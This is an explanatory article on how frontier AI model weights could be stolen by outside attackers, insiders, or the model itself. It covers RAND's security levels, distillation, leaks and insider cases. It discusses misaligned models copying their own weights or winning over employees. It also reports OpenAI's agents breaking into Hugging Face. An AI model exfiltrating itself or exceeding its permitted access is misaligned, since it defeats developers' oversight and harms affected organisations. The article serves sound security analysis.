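# Theft of AI Model Weights by Outsiders, Insiders and the Model Itself

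## What model weights are and what a thief would gain

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions that use the weights, and uses the result to predict what text should come next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over an enormous amount of text until the predictions become good. Nearly everything the finished model can do, from writing software to refusing a dangerous request, comes from their final values. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, given suitable software and hardware, and its maker can no longer control how they use it.

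Frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the best current capability, mostly keep their weights secret. A foreign intelligence service or a criminal group might break in from outside and take them. So might an insider, meaning a person with authorised access, such as an employee, a contractor or a supplier. Researchers also worry about the model itself. A misaligned model, one that acts on aims its developers did not intend and would reject, could bring about the copying of its own weights, which the literature calls self-exfiltration. (Exfiltration is the security trade's word for moving data out of a protected system without permission.)

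Much of the defence against outsiders, insiders and the model itself relies on keeping systems apart. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to limit what a program or an AI agent can reach. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. An attacker who has a zero-day may get through a sandbox even if its owners have kept it fully up to date.

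### Size, and what it takes to run a copy

The standard reference on the subject is a study by RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, whose team interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies. The team put the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes, based on an estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and expected later models to be substantially larger. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes.

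RAND argues that the size of the weights helps the defender, because unauthorised copying of such a large file is easier to notice or prevent. That is true of copying over a network, but two terabytes fit on a hard drive from an ordinary shop, so size gives much less protection against someone who can plug a device into the right machine.

A thief with the file needs two more things. The first is computing power for inference, which means running the trained model. RAND cites a cost of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. A thousand tokens make about 750 words. Reported training costs, by comparison, were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These are old prices, but the gap between them explains most of the appeal of theft, since the thief avoids the cost of training. Despite the low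 price per word, even a single working copy needs a server with many AI chips, because a model of several terabytes is too big for the fast memory of any one chip. A service for millions of users needs data centres.

The other requirement is the architecture, the structure the model has before training begins. This includes how many layers of calculation there are, how wide they are and how they connect. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

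### What the copy is worth

A lab restrains a public model by training it to refuse some requests and by surrounding it with filters, usage monitoring and the power to close accounts. Someone who steals the weights avoids those outside controls and can also alter the trained refusals, which are part of the weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes exfiltration as taking the model entirely out of the developer's control, so that an adversary can remove its safety measures by fine-tuning, a further, much smaller round of training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that the adversary could then distribute the unrestrained version at scale. It also warns that a rival that steals weights could wipe out the technological lead of the lab's home country, which may be years long.

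It is less clear how much of this a real thief would want. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that its author calls hastily written, Banerjee doubts that stealing weights would make much money. A state that served a stolen model to paying customers would compete with the original developer on price, with fewer chips and none of the developer's economies of scale. It could instead sell the weights to another state, and Banerjee guesses at a price of $100 million or more. But Banerjee then argues that the price would be lower if free, downloadable models are only a couple of months behind the best secret ones, because the buyer would gain only that lead.

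Banerjee makes an exception for models that the lab has not yet released. If a lab's newest internal model sped up its AI research fivefold, a lagging country that copied it could speed up its own research in the same way and might overtake the leader. This hypothetical partly reconciles the post with the warning about years of lost lead. A rival that copies a model already on sale gets a version without safeguards but gains rather little time. It could gain a great deal of time by copying a model that speeds up the development of its successors.

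### Why the weights and not the ideas

Labs have other secrets, including the methods and design know-how behind a model. RAND focused on weights because it considers them more valuable to a thief and easier to guard.

It argues that the weights are valuable because they combine all the costly ingredients: computing power, training data and improvements in method. Someone who steals only the design still has to assemble the rest. This argument is strongest for a thief who wants to use the capability now. A rival with large data centres might reasonably prefer the ideas, which it could use in every later model but could not get from the weights. Banerjee expects a thief to learn the architecture from stolen weights but little else about how the lab made the model, unless the lab had trained the model on internal documents.

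Weights are easier to guard than an architecture or training data. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and researchers and engineers all over the company need to know it. Hardly anyone needs to read the weights. Staff and customers need the model's answers, which a lab can supply through an interface that never lets them copy the weights. Training data is harder to keep exclusive because much of it came from public sources or commercial sellers.

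A later RAND study supports this by contrast. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) tried to apply the 2024 method to design knowledge and found that this knowledge generally has no single digital form that a lab could isolate. It is spread over source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories, and some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They listed 44 routes of attack, compared with 38 for weights. Their stricter levels of protection require isolated facilities and limits on travel and communication, which would change researchers' daily work.

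### Five places to guard

"Easier" is relative, because a lab cannot simply lock its weights away. RAND considers five settings in which they need protection.

During training, the weights change constantly across a large cluster of chips, and the software saves copies at intervals so that a crash does not destroy months of work. Each copy is worth stealing. In the research setting, staff experiment on large trained models, for example by fine-tuning them. (RAND leaves out research on small models.) This work requires more flexible access than ordinary use does, so it is harder to limit staff to a narrow interface.

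Internal deployment means that the lab's own employees use a model, often before the public can. By Banerjee's argument, internally deployed models are the most tempting to steal. However, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* judges that stealing an internally deployed model is probably no easier than stealing a publicly deployed one, and possibly harder.

Labs serve models to the public through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. Customers expect a reply at any hour, so the lab cannot completely disconnect the machines that hold the weights from the outside world. RAND's description of this setting also includes two features that give some customers slightly more access to the model: they can see the probabilities it assigned to possible next words, and they can fine-tune it on their own data.

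The last setting is the customer's own premises, where the customer runs the model independently of the lab. A bank or a defence ministry may want this so that its data never leaves the building. The safety of the weights then depends on the customer's guards, staff and software. *AI Security Priorities* describes a hope that hardware could itself enforce custody of the weights in such places, including highly sensitive national security sites.

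Copies of one model can be in several of these settings at once, and a thief needs only the least protected one. RAND therefore treats gathering all copies onto a small number of monitored systems as a critical early step for a lab.

### Distillation and open release

Public argument about "stealing AI" is often about distillation rather than the theft of weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the "student", to imitate a stronger one, the "teacher", using the teacher's answers. The developer never holds the teacher's weights, and the student is a different model with its own weights.

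Distillation is a common technique, and labs also use it on their own models, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's models. In April the White House complained that distillation campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the advisory said these companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of interactions with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late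 2024. The agencies still regard distillation itself as legitimate, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) noted.

A billion tokens of English text take up roughly four gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of a frontier model's weights, and they leave the lab as answers to customers' questions. Securing the stored weights therefore doesn't prevent distillation, and the lab has to spot suspicious accounts and patterns of questions instead. RAND still includes distillation in its list of attacks because its study covers mimicry of weights as well as copying. It separately lists model extraction, in which an attacker tries to work out a model's actual parameters from its responses, which is much closer to theft in the ordinary sense.

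Many developers give their weights away on purpose. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through controlled interfaces such as an API or a chat product. An open or open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run, fine-tune and inspect. Chinese developers have embraced open release, and researchers told CBS News that this is narrowing the gap in capability with the United States (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). An open release, like a theft, cannot be undone. RAND observes that securing particular copies no longer has any value once the weights are public.

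### The public record

RAND, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the best of its day. In February 2023, Meta began offering the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and by early March someone had posted a copy online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral also appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and attributed it to an employee of a customer with early access.

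Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in at the lab. Meta and Mistral had given the weights to outsiders, and someone passed them on. This makes the two cases easier to reconcile with the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, which found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

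A year later the finding appears to stand. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), published on 5 December, summarised a *Financial Times* report that security reviewers doubted either company could keep out skilled government hackers. Even that article described theft as a danger rather than something that had happened.

The closest test of the finding in 2026 was the July break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. These did not include a frontier model's weights. OpenAI said in an updated statement, reported by Quartz (2026), that the model involved had been "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from further research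 access. An opinion post, *…but have the weights left the server?*, objected that nobody had made OpenAI show that the model had not copied itself elsewhere, though it called such a copy unlikely. The objection is fair, but it is not evidence of a theft.

The lack of publicly reported thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions of this type go undetected for years. A state that had stolen an American model would also have good reason to keep quiet. Banerjee notes that getting caught would have diplomatic consequences, and that the labs would probably tighten their security and prevent a second theft.

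## Outside attackers and the five security levels

With so few public cases to learn from, a lab has to plan its defences around what attackers could do. RAND's 2024 study is the main published attempt to work that out. It sorts attackers into five classes, lists 38 routes to the weights and describes five levels of security, one for each class. Each level sets out what a lab would probably need to keep out that class of attacker. The study does not say how much security any particular model should have.

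### How RAND built the framework

Of the 32 interviewees, six worked on information security for national security agencies, six were prominent figures in the security industry, and fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies. Four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats. The team also read academic papers, commercial security reports, government guidance and press coverage.

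For most routes on the list, RAND found evidence that someone had used the method successfully against a real system. It also included some that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, among them several attacks specific to AI. A few others are based on statements from several experts that real cases exist but are not public, so readers can't check them.

The experts then rated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps must follow. The score also accounts for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. RAND showed them draft scores, asked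 for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Because some experts gave only ranges or remarks, RAND calls the published scores a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average.

Even an attack with a low score is a threat if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty would succeed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The experts imagined a company with basic security, so their scores help show which attacks a lab has to consider, but they don't measure how well a lab with strong security would resist them.

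### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines each by a hypothetical team with a certain size, budget and time for one operation. A real operation belongs in a class if it is roughly as capable as that team, or somewhat less capable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same definitions in 2026 for the theft of design knowledge.

| Class | Team and time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
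|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security, for several days | Up to $1,000 | No existing infrastructure or access to the organisation | Many hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack completely at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, but no access | Many professional hackers; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority work |
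| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, but no access; or an insider with far fewer resources and significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
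| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | State resources, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

The classes are points on a continuum, and by definition each one includes all the abilities of those below it. "Cyber-capable institutions" are mainly intelligence agencies and state-sponsored hacking groups.

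The same state can mount OC4 or OC5 operations, depending on how much it wants the target. RAND estimates that the top nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. That seems plausible given a *Washington Post* report, which RAND cites, that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. States mount OC5 operations against only a few targets. A lab therefore has to judge how highly a foreign government would rank its model, and that ranking could change quickly if the model started to speed up AI research.

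### Thirty-eight routes in nine categories

Fifteen of the routes belong to ordinary digital security, which RAND divides into four categories. An attacker can run unauthorised code on the lab's machines, usually through a software flaw, or misuse genuine credentials, such as an employee's password. The attacker can also undermine the access control system, which decides who may open what, or get around it, for example by finding a less carefully stored copy of the weights.

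A fifth category holds five attacks specific to AI, including distillation, model extraction and exploiting flaws in the software that labs use to build and run models. Three more routes involve gaining access to data or networks that are hard to reach, for example by wiretapping.

Unauthorised physical access is the largest category, with seven routes that range from carrying a small device into a building to a military takeover. Supply chain attacks account for three routes, in which the attacker goes through the lab's equipment, its vendors or the outside code it builds into its systems. The last category, human intelligence, has five routes, including bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

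RAND stresses that security against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. A lab that spends heavily on software defences can still lose its weights to a bribed employee. Even organisations that invest heavily in security, including Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies, have suffered severe breaches.

### What a state can do that a criminal can't

RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 routes likely infeasible for OC1, OC2 and OC3 (a score of 1) but feasible for OC4 or OC5 (a score above 1). A lab that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered these eight. But states and criminal gangs can use many of the same routes, and much of a state's advantage comes from using them better.

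One reason is that states can reuse expensive tools. According to RAND, a zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. Security analysts sometimes rate a system by what it would cost to break in, but RAND considers this misleading when the attacker is a state. Once a state has bought a tool, using it on another victim costs relatively little, though each use raises the risk of detection. An earlier RAND study found that a zero-day typically stayed unknown to outsiders for five years after discovery. Reuse would help explain the OC4 budget of $10 million for 100 people over a year, which is $100,000 each and would leave little for new tools after salaries.

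States can also collect flaws in bulk. RAND cites a Chinese law that requires people to report new flaws to the government before they tell the software's maker. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. A large collection helps an attacker because defenders usually rely on several layers of protection, hoping that one will hold if another fails. An attacker with two zero-days may get stuck at the third layer, while one with 50 can probably continue and may be able to disable the monitoring software on the way.

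Another difference is that an OC4 team includes people trained to recruit informants and enter buildings, and its government can give them legal cover. RAND mostly assumes that the state is foreign and wants to stay hidden. A lab would have a much harder time protecting its weights if the intelligence services of the country where it operates were willing to use state power against it.

Criminals and states both attack through suppliers. Between December 2025 and August 2026, criminals broke into one software provider and used it to take data from roughly 200 of its customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A state can also own the supplier. RAND's example is Crypto AG, an encryption company that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned, and whose devices they weakened. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks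 through the software supply chain as highly feasible for every class of attacker, but thought that tampering with hardware was substantially harder for OC1 and OC2, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long presence on the ground.

A state's OC5 team may also work on one target for years. The criminals in Anthropic's report moved quickly, in one case going from first access to bulk theft in hours. A few months without signs of a breach are therefore stronger evidence against a criminal break-in than against a state one.

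### From attacker to security level

General security standards, such as the American government's Cybersecurity Framework, have moved away from fixed levels in recent years and let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND thinks this is reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem when a theft could harm the public, because companies can have very different ideas of what "secure" means. RAND therefore defined each security level, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker the system should stop.

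| Level | What the system should achieve | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | Standard commercial products and sensible settings |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts of moderate effort or without a specific target (OC2) | Good practice across the whole organisation |
| SL3 | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Fewer people and less software near the weights; two independent layers of security |
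| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Critical protections built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Have a plausible claim to thwart most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions (OC5) | Complete network isolation, except for models in production use; eight independent layers |

RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it estimates are the minimum. The feasibility scores determined where most measures went. If a route scored above 1 for a class of attacker, the measures against it belong in that class's level. For example, if the experts gave a route a 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 and a 3 for OC4, measures against it would first appear in SL4. RAND adjusted the results in further rounds of consultation, partly because measures interact and partly because a lab needs some redundancy.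 The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 should also have everything from SL1 to SL3.

At SL1, RAND advises a lab to buy security products rather than build its own, which would probably introduce more flaws than they fix. SL2 is mostly about avoiding blind spots. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level.

Starting at SL3, the lab has to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access or ability, such as an employee's login, a zero-day or more hours spent studying the system than its developers have spent. At SL4, for the most critical points, RAND no longer trusts ordinary hardware or any assurance that rests on software alone. The security team also needs experience of dealing with intelligence agencies and the authority to resist other departments' requests for exceptions. These measures reduce convenience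 and productivity far more than those of SL3.

SL5 has the most cautious definition of the five, and RAND (2024) said that no lab could yet achieve it. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, although RAND avoided measures that would require novel research. RAND expected that labs would need help from the national security community. It said that protecting an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers was not currently feasible, and that developing and deploying the critical measures might take around five years. Mehta (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that security assessments still placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 in December 2026.

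### How much the experts agreed

The framework is most solid at its lower levels, where RAND's experts largely agreed on what OC1 to OC3 could do and on what belongs in SL1 and SL2. They differed over details of SL3, with some wanting it slightly stricter and others slightly looser.

Experts disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Their views ranged from some who thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to some who thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Opinions also varied much more about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence operations than about ordinary hacking. Most experts agreed that nobody really knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

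Experts may disagree partly because they have seen different things. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked about advanced physical protections, some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential against states. The intelligence veterans may know of operations that the others have never heard of, or they may overrate the methods of their own profession, and people outside the field can't easily tell which.

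The scores probably understate the threat from states, because state operations are secret and an estimate based on known cases makes such attacks look rarer and harder than they are. RAND warns that its assessments may be too low for this reason, and adds that capable states probably have methods unknown to any of the experts.

A more basic limitation is that RAND did not test the levels with actual attacks. The claim that SL3 would "likely" stop ten professionals working for several months is the considered opinion of well-placed people, who did not agree about SL4 and SL5. Labs can reasonably use the benchmarks to find gaps in their security, as RAND recommends, but the benchmarks are much less reliable for showing that an attack would fail.

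### One scale for unlike attackers

OC3 includes both criminal gangs and lone employees. A gang has money and skill but has to break in from outside, while an employee may have little skill but already work close to the weights. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, though it admits that the measures needed overlap only partly. SL3 includes both sets of measures.

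For each route, RAND's OC3 score reflects whichever member of the class is best at it. Together, the scores describe an attacker with the gang's tools and the employee's access, whom a lab may never face unless the gang recruits the employee. This errs on the side of caution, but a single label can also hide an uneven defence. A lab rated "almost SL3" could be well protected against gangs and poorly protected against its own staff, or the reverse.

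### What states have done so far

There is good public evidence that states, and China in particular, want American AI technology. Evidence of attempts to steal weights is much thinner.

OpenAI said that in 2024 a group with apparent ties to China posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malicious attachments to its employees. The attachments could have let the group take screenshots and copy data, but OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that the attempt failed. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

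Broader statistics on cyberattacks are hard to apply to AI labs. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector to groups linked to China. The figure covers April 2025 to March 2026 and includes makers of hardware, semiconductors and software as well as IT consultants, TechInformed reported. It doesn't show how many of the intrusions targeted AI labs or whether any were attempts to steal weights.

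Google reported in February 2026 that state hacking groups had not breached any frontier models, but that private companies and researchers had tried to clone them, according to Paganini (2026), in *Google*. The Chinese distillation campaigns fit this pattern. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them. The campaigns may reduce the incentive to break in, because a country gains less from stealing a model's weights if its companies can already learn a lot from the model's answers. That wouldn't apply to a model the lab keeps for internal use.

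Criminals may steal a model to extort its owner. SiliconANGLE, citing Google's research, reported that extortionists stole a healthcare organisation's own AI model and its drug research, and demanded money to keep them private. The victim was not a frontier lab, but the case shows how a thief without the chips to run a model or a buyer for it could still profit by threatening to release it. The same threat would presumably bring in more money from a company whose business depends on keeping its weights secret.

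### Attackers with AI

RAND measured attackers' resources in people, months and dollars. AI can now do much of those people's work. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. It cited a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a Russian espionage operator, each of whom kept up attacks on multiple victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The Russian operation targeted more than 20 organisations and stole, among other things, a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Anthropic concluded that investigators can no longer rely on an attack's sophistication to tell who is behind it.

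These were the most notable cases that Anthropic found, and it says they are not typical, but other sources report similar uses of AI. Meserole (2026) told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at every stage of an attack, and that AI had also made relatively unskilled criminals profitable. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies support. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google's threat researchers identified, for the first time, a criminal using a zero-day that they believe AI helped to develop. In December, American officials said they suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool to breach several government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to a *New York Times* report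 summarised in AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

RAND's scale can account for some of this, because it defines attackers by comparison. A lone hacker whose AI agents match ten experienced professionals belongs in OC3, whatever the budget. But a lab should then expect many more OC3 attackers than it would have in 2024, and SL2 will stop fewer of the people it was meant to stop. If zero-days become easy to find, some criminals could also build up the kind of stock that RAND associated with states. AI helps less with OC4's other advantages, such as legal cover, human agents on the ground and access built up over decades. Members of the RAND team have since called for a national "sprint" towards SL5, in a proposal for IFP, an American think tank. They too expect AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources.

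### The model as an attacker

All five of RAND's attacker classes consist of people who use AI as a tool, and none of the 38 attack routes begins with a model acting on its own aims. Even in the category of attacks specific to AI, a person exploits the model or the software around it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues come a little closer, warning that AI systems can themselves become a means of attack. A coding assistant with broad access might accidentally show an employee information that the employee has no right to see, or an outsider might tamper with training data so that the finished model leaks secrets when something triggers it. Neither of their examples involves a model planning the leak itself.

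A misaligned model inside a lab would most resemble the insider in OC3, who has few resources but a great deal of access. Some SL3 measures might work against it, since they assume an attacker who is already inside. But RAND's experts scored the routes only for human attackers.

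## Insiders who turn against the lab

Insiders already have permission to use a lab's systems, while outside attackers may spend months trying to get in. Insider defection is when an insider chooses to use that permission on behalf of an outsider or a model, or for personal ends.

Some insiders steal model weights for money or because of a grievance. Others work for a foreign state, which may have recruited or threatened them after they joined the lab, or helped them get the job under a false name. Others help a thief unintentionally, because someone tricked them into opening a malicious file or approving a request that looked genuine. An employee might also knowingly help a misaligned model escape.

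Some defences work better against some motives than others. A background check may reveal debts or a false identity, but it can't predict whether an honest employee will fall for a trick or take a model's side. A rule that nobody can copy the weights without a second person works in much the same way whatever the employee's motive.

### Where Anthropic draws the line

Anthropic said in May 2025 that its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard covers "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" or "state-compromised" ones. Anthropic classes insiders as sophisticated if they have any access to the systems that process model weights, and as basic if they have none, regardless of their skill. A naive engineer who works on the servers that run Claude would therefore count as sophisticated, but a devious employee in the sales department would not.

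The standard therefore covers people who would first have to get closer to the weights. Until 14 May 2025, it excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision and announced about a week later that its ASL-3 protections were in place. How minor the change was is hard to judge without knowing how many employees have access to those systems, and Anthropic has not published that number.

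It is also unclear who counts as an insider. Anthropic runs its models partly on other companies' cloud servers, and some of those companies' staff may be able to reach the machines. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these staff are a gap in the protection, since Anthropic promises in its security standard to stop corporate espionage teams. The post rejects the reply that the May 2025 change put these staff out of scope. Anthropic requires its cloud partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against their own insiders, but outsiders can't see how well the partners apply them.

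Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still left sophisticated insiders out of scope in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by the security blog rud.is. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could currently stop such insiders. Some of its controls would hinder them, but Anthropic does not claim that these would be enough.

### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

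The best-documented case of insider theft from an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Prosecutors said he took information about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models, including chip blueprints, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He did not take model weights.

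Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in May 2019. He began copying files while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account, according to trial evidence described in VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He negotiated to become the Chinese company's chief technology officer and later founded his own company in Shanghai. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the documents to his own computer.

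The authorities arrested Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as intended to benefit the People's Republic of China. On 20 August, however, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions. To prove that charge, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and the judge found too little evidence of this. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but let the trade-secret convictions stand.

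On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, on the Chinese startup investor MiraclePlus and on three entities connected with it. By then Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

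On the evidence that survived, this was a theft for personal gain, although the government had presented it as espionage. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyer disputed even the gain, telling the jury that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. If prosecutors with search powers and an 11-day trial could not establish whom the theft was meant to benefit, a lab's security team will often have to act without knowing.

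Google detected the theft and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but the uploads lasted almost a year. Two thousand pages of documents might take up several megabytes, perhaps a hundred-thousandth of the size of a frontier model, and would hardly stand out among the files an engineer handles in a year.

The sentence was also far below the maximum of ten years on each count, which is not unusual. Peter Kisang Kim, a former engineer at the chip company Broadcom, received eight months for consulting stolen trade secrets while working for a Chinese startup, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. A court might punish the theft of a frontier model more severely. But if a state would pay $100 million for one, as Banerjee guesses, a year in prison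 probably won't deter everyone who could supply it.

### The contractors who used Mythos Preview

The clearest public case of insiders misusing access to a frontier model came in April 2026. It involved Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the company had offered only to selected customers because of its hacking ability. SiliconANGLE reported that members of an online forum had gained access with the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and had been using the model regularly. A source said they had not used it for hacking.

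Anthropic's *Risk Report* gave a somewhat different account of what seems to be the same incident. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, companies whose workers rate and correct a model's answers, exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform. They obtained an API key, a sort of password for software, and used it to access models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks, and they could access Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

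The contractors took no weights and reached no customer data, and nobody broke into Anthropic's core networks. Anthropic learned of the problem only after weeks of misuse, from an outside tip. It then cut off the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

According to the same report, roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's training through its human feedback platforms, and only the outside vendors had vetted them. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. Such a job would not have brought anyone close to the weights, but it shows that a determined infiltrator could look for an easier way in than passing a lab's vetting of its own employees.

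### Employees who work for a state

In the filing for its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure people it had already hired, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

The public evidence mostly concerns attempts and suspicions. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a data-analysis company. These incidents suggest that someone wanted information about the companies or their staff, but not that an employee turned against their employer. There is no public case of a state using a recruited employee to steal a frontier model's weights, though a successful theft might well stay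 secret.

### Could a model win over an employee?

There is very little public evidence that a model could persuade an employee to help it escape. No case has been documented, and apparently no published experiment has tested this on the staff who control access to weights.

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company uses Mythos Preview widely as an autonomous agent but does not give it permission to manage access controls. A model in that position that wanted more access might need help from someone who already had it. This is not evidence that a model would look for an accomplice, or that anyone would agree to help.

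The labs' risk assessments hardly address the question. The *Alignment Risk Update* lists six ways a misaligned model could cause serious harm, including self-exfiltration, and the *Risk Report* of August lists eight. Neither list mentions a model winning over an employee. Anthropic may have considered this under another heading, because its general description of the threat includes a model manipulating an organisation's decisions.

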